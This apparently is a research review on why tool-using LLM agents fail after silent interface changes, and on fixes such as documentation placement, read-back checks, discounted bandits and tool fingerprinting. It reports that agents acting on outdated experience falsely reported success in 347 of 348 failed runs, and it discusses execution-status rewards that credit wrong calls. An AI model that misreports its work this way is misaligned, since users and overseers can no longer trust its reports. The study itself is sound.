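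Users can change their minds even when the tools and their definitions stay the same. Gan and colleagues' LinUCB harness recovered from such changes better than their success-rate table did, but an agent can also ask users what they now want.

### Agents that repeat an outdated call

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how interface changes affect agents that remember. It used small calendar, task and mail services, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar names the participants field "attendees" and the other names it "guests". Agents completed one task and then a similar one, either on the same version (valid experience) or on the other version (outdated experience). A third group, the novices, did only the second task. The services replied "accepted" to calls in the old form and ignored whatever they didn't recognise.

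The table shows success on the final task, from a study of 12,624 episodes across six models. Agents could always find the documentation with one search. The incomplete version gave the range of a number but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest.

| Documentation and change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete; a number changes meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
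| Complete; a number changes meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Complete; a field or value changes, and only the documentation shows it | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete; a field or value changes, and the tool definition shows it | 100% | 100% | 49% |

In the last row, experienced agents still failed about half the time, even though the definition in front of them included the new field name, because they had stopped checking. When only the documentation gave the field names, novices searched it in every run, while experienced agents searched it in at most 6% of runs. One agent noticed that the definition no longer listed a field and wrote, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." With complete documentation, agents reported that they had done the task in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

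These numbers let a developer estimate when memory is worth using. If a share q of the agent's stored experience is outdated, the average success rate with incomplete documentation is 100 − 77q, which beats the novices' 63% if q is below 48%. With complete documentation and a changed number, the limit is 21%. With a changed field, novices already succeed every time, so memory can save lookups but can't raise success. If interfaces changed no faster than the entries in Bharti's registry, the outdated share of month-old memories would stay well under both limits. But the estimate treats all failures as equally bad and doesn't cover the few tools that change constantly.

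The failure also appeared when the agent kept its experience outside the conversation. In tests where the final request depended on the earlier task, outdated experience lowered success by 53 points when it was kept in the conversation, 27 in a memory file, 20 in retrieved notes and 30 in a saved script. More practice lowered success with outdated experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

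### What the remedies cost

Xu and colleagues tested several additions to the final task, in which agents had outdated experience in the conversation and complete documentation. When given valid experience, agents succeeded every time and needed an average of 2.9 model calls per task.

| Addition | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 |
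| Instruction in the system prompt to check the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the user's message | 99% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself in the user's message | 99% | 2.9 |
| The service returns the stored object after every write | 79% | 4.6 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

The placement of the instruction mattered a great deal. In the first task, 98% of agents followed the system prompt and searched the documentation, but in the second only 4% did, and agents copied what they had done before. Placing the documentation next to the request fixed nearly everything, in effect by making experienced agents read the current definitions again. When nothing had changed and the agents' experience was still valid, an instruction to check raised model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and input tokens by 40%.

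When the documentation was incomplete, the same instruction in the user's message raised success only from 23% to 25%, because the documentation didn't contain the answer. Reading back the result raised success to 69%, but took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for an agent with valid experience.

Agents also copy checks from earlier tasks in the conversation. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that included a read-back step, 84% of runs with outdated experience read back their result, and success rose from 46% to 88%. A memory system could store records that contain such a check, but Xu and colleagues tested this only with the record already in the conversation.

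The services were small and artificial, and every change came right after a success and produced no error. Real changes are rarer and sometimes cause visible failures, so the percentages show how badly an agent does after a silent change, not how often it will face one.

### When "accepted" counts as a reward

Xu and colleagues did not train a learner on the service's replies, so what follows is inferred from their results. If action-level feedback comes from execution status, a wrong call gets positive feedback when the service answers "accepted". A memory system that keeps successful calls would store the outdated call as a new success and show it to the agent again. An LLM judge that saw only the agent's final message would make the same mistake in nearly every case.

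OLIVIA's reward does not depend on the arguments in a call, so the calendar function would keep its ranking, as it should, but the learner would get no sign that the events have no participants.

Silent acceptance also occurs in commercial services. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately malformed requests to services from 27 vendors through Monid, a company they are affiliated with. When the broken rule appeared only in descriptive text, 44 of 61 requests failed without an error. When the rule was in a form that software can check, all 111 requests produced an error. On one people-search service, writing a company-size range as "51-200" instead of "51,200" returned 160,884 records, the same number as leaving the range out. The correct form returned 28,417.

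Agents rarely recovered from such failures. Of 94 runs that ended with no results, 11 retried with a different value and none found the right one. Listing the permitted values in the tool definition reduced one kind of error from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. This one-line change fixes a type of problem that agents could not learn to fix from the feedback "accepted".

If the vendor won't fix the definition, the learner needs a different signal. The agent can check the state by reading back the stored result on a sample of calls. If it checks one call in ten at random, it will catch a broken interface after ten calls on average, using a tenth as many checks as full checking.

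### How slowly an average unlearns

Even with honest feedback, a learner that weighs all its data equally takes a long time to change its mind. Suppose a tool succeeds 200 times in one context and then stops working. After k failures, its estimated reward is

$$\frac{200}{200+k}$$

which reaches one half only at k = 200. OLIVIA's starting score counts as one more observation and hardly changes this.

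Discounting multiplies the weight of all earlier observations by a constant γ whenever a new one arrives. In LinUCB, the program replaces $A_a$ with $\gamma A_a+uu^\top$ and $b_a$ with $\gamma b_a+ru$. With γ = 0.95, the 200 successes have a combined weight of about 20. The total weight stays near 20 as failures arrive, so the estimated success rate after k failures is approximately $0.95^k$, which falls below one half after 14 failures.

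| Event | Estimate reaches | Plain average | Discount of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool stops working | 0.8 | 50 calls | 5 calls |
| Tool stops working | 0.5 | 200 calls | 14 calls |
| Tool now works half the time | 0.7 | 300 calls | 18 calls |

The agent abandons the tool when its score drops below that of the next best one, so the delay depends on how well the alternatives score. If another tool scores 0.8, an agent using the plain average wastes 50 calls before switching, while one using the discounted average wastes 5. The last row shows that a partial decline is harder to notice than a complete breakdown. A learner with a longer history takes even longer to switch, so an agent will be slowest to leave the tools it relies on most.

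### The price of forgetting

When a learner discounts old results, its estimates stay noisy however long it runs. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the estimate for a tool that works 80% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.064. If a second tool works 75% of the time and the agent tries both regularly, the worse tool will have the higher estimate about 30% of the time. With a plain average, this would happen about 12% of the time after 200 calls to each tool, and less often after more calls.

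Forgetting also makes the learner explore again. As $A_a$ shrinks, LinUCB's bonus for an idle tool grows, which helps the learner rediscover a tool that has recovered but also sends requests to tools it had good reason to drop. In one of Taberner-Miller's tests with a tight budget, a router with forgetting and no budget control spent 2.6 times its limit before anything had changed, compared with 1.07 times without forgetting. Taberner-Miller therefore caps the growth of the bonus and chooses the forgetting rate together with α. Tuning only for performance on stable data usually selects no forgetting.

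A learner with a short memory responds badly to changes that later reverse. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) proves this for two options whose rewards rise and fall in a regular cycle while one remains better on average. A learner that averages over a full cycle never switches to the worse option, but one with a memory shorter than half the cycle does so with a probability that stays above a fixed level. For example, a learner that remembered only the last few hours could abandon a search service that slows down every afternoon, even if that service were better on average.

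The developer also has to decide whether old observations lose weight with every request or only when the agent calls the tool. Taberner-Miller's router discounts by 0.997 per request, so an observation loses half its weight after about 231 requests. If the agent needs a tool once in 1,000 requests, the tool's data would keep only 5% of its weight between calls. Discounting only when the agent calls the tool avoids this loss, but then a tool that changed six months ago still has its old score if the agent hasn't called it since. Neither setting suits both the majority of entries in Bharti's registry, which never change, and the few that change all the time.

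### Methods for changing rewards

Two of the three main ways to make a bandit follow changing rewards are discounting and a sliding window. Discounting also works with Thompson sampling, as *Autodiscover* (2026) describes. A sliding window uses only the most recent W rounds. In the version that *Ballad* (2026) applies to choosing among language models, any option not tried within the window gets an infinite score, which forces the learner to try it again. This is sensible for six models, but with 3,000 tools and a window of 1,000 calls, at least 2,000 tools would always be outside the window, and the agent would do nothing but retry them.

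The third approach is to run an ordinary bandit and restart it when a detector finds a change. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines a detector with scheduled exploration, since a learner can't notice a change in an option it never tries. The method needs no advance knowledge of how often rewards change, and it consistently outperformed discounting, windows and other restarting methods in nine bandit settings. Restarts work better for sudden changes, such as a new release of a tool, than for slow declines.

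The theoretical guarantees are weak for agents. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) gives a discounted method whose regret grows no faster than $d^{2/3}\,\Gamma^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ when the reward weights change Γ times, ignoring constants and logarithms. If changes are rare, the average loss per call shrinks as the number of calls grows. But with d = 2,560 dimensions, T = 6,000 calls and a single change, the formula gives about 62,000, ten times the loss from failing every call.

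The closest test to an agent's situation is Taberner-Miller's simulation of a silent drop in quality, though it involves models, not tools. One of three language models became about 18% worse for 608 prompts while its price stayed the same. The router with discounting used only the judge's scores and cut that model's share of requests from 71% to 50%. After the model recovered, its share rose only to 54%, although the average reward returned to 97.5% of its earlier level. The scores came from a fixed table with no delay or missing feedback, so a live agent would probably react more slowly.

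### Checking the tool itself

An agent's program can sometimes detect a change before it affects any user. The simplest check is to store a fingerprint of each tool's definition with what the agent has learned about the tool, and to review that knowledge when the fingerprint changes. Bharti recommends this for security audits, together with regular checks of the whole registry. Checking only the 5% of known entries that had changed most in the past caught about 20% of later description changes among all known entries.

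A fingerprint of a tool's definition misses changes in the tool's behaviour, which ProbeID is meant to catch. When a developer first approves a tool, ProbeID records the tool's responses to as many as 512 test inputs. Before a later use, it sends some of these inputs again and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 16 agent tasks in which altered copies had replaced some tools. Without the check, 15 tasks received at least one wrong value, compared with 9 when the check was used. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools needed an object that an earlier call had to create. Task success on the benchmark was 100% with or without the check, so the ordinary score did not reflect the corrupted values.

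The full check takes up to 512 calls per tool. In a separate analysis of the recorded responses, a simpler test for exact equality needed only 64 calls to refuse every altered tool that the inputs could expose. The full check refuses harmless updates until someone records new responses. It is safe only for tools that change nothing or run in a test copy.

A learner could partially reset a tool's record when a check fails. It could scale down the tool's 200 old successes to count as 10, so that 10 failures would bring the estimate to one half, while a tool that still works would keep its high score. It could leave the data for every other tool alone, which avoids constantly discounting them all. None of these studies tested this combination.
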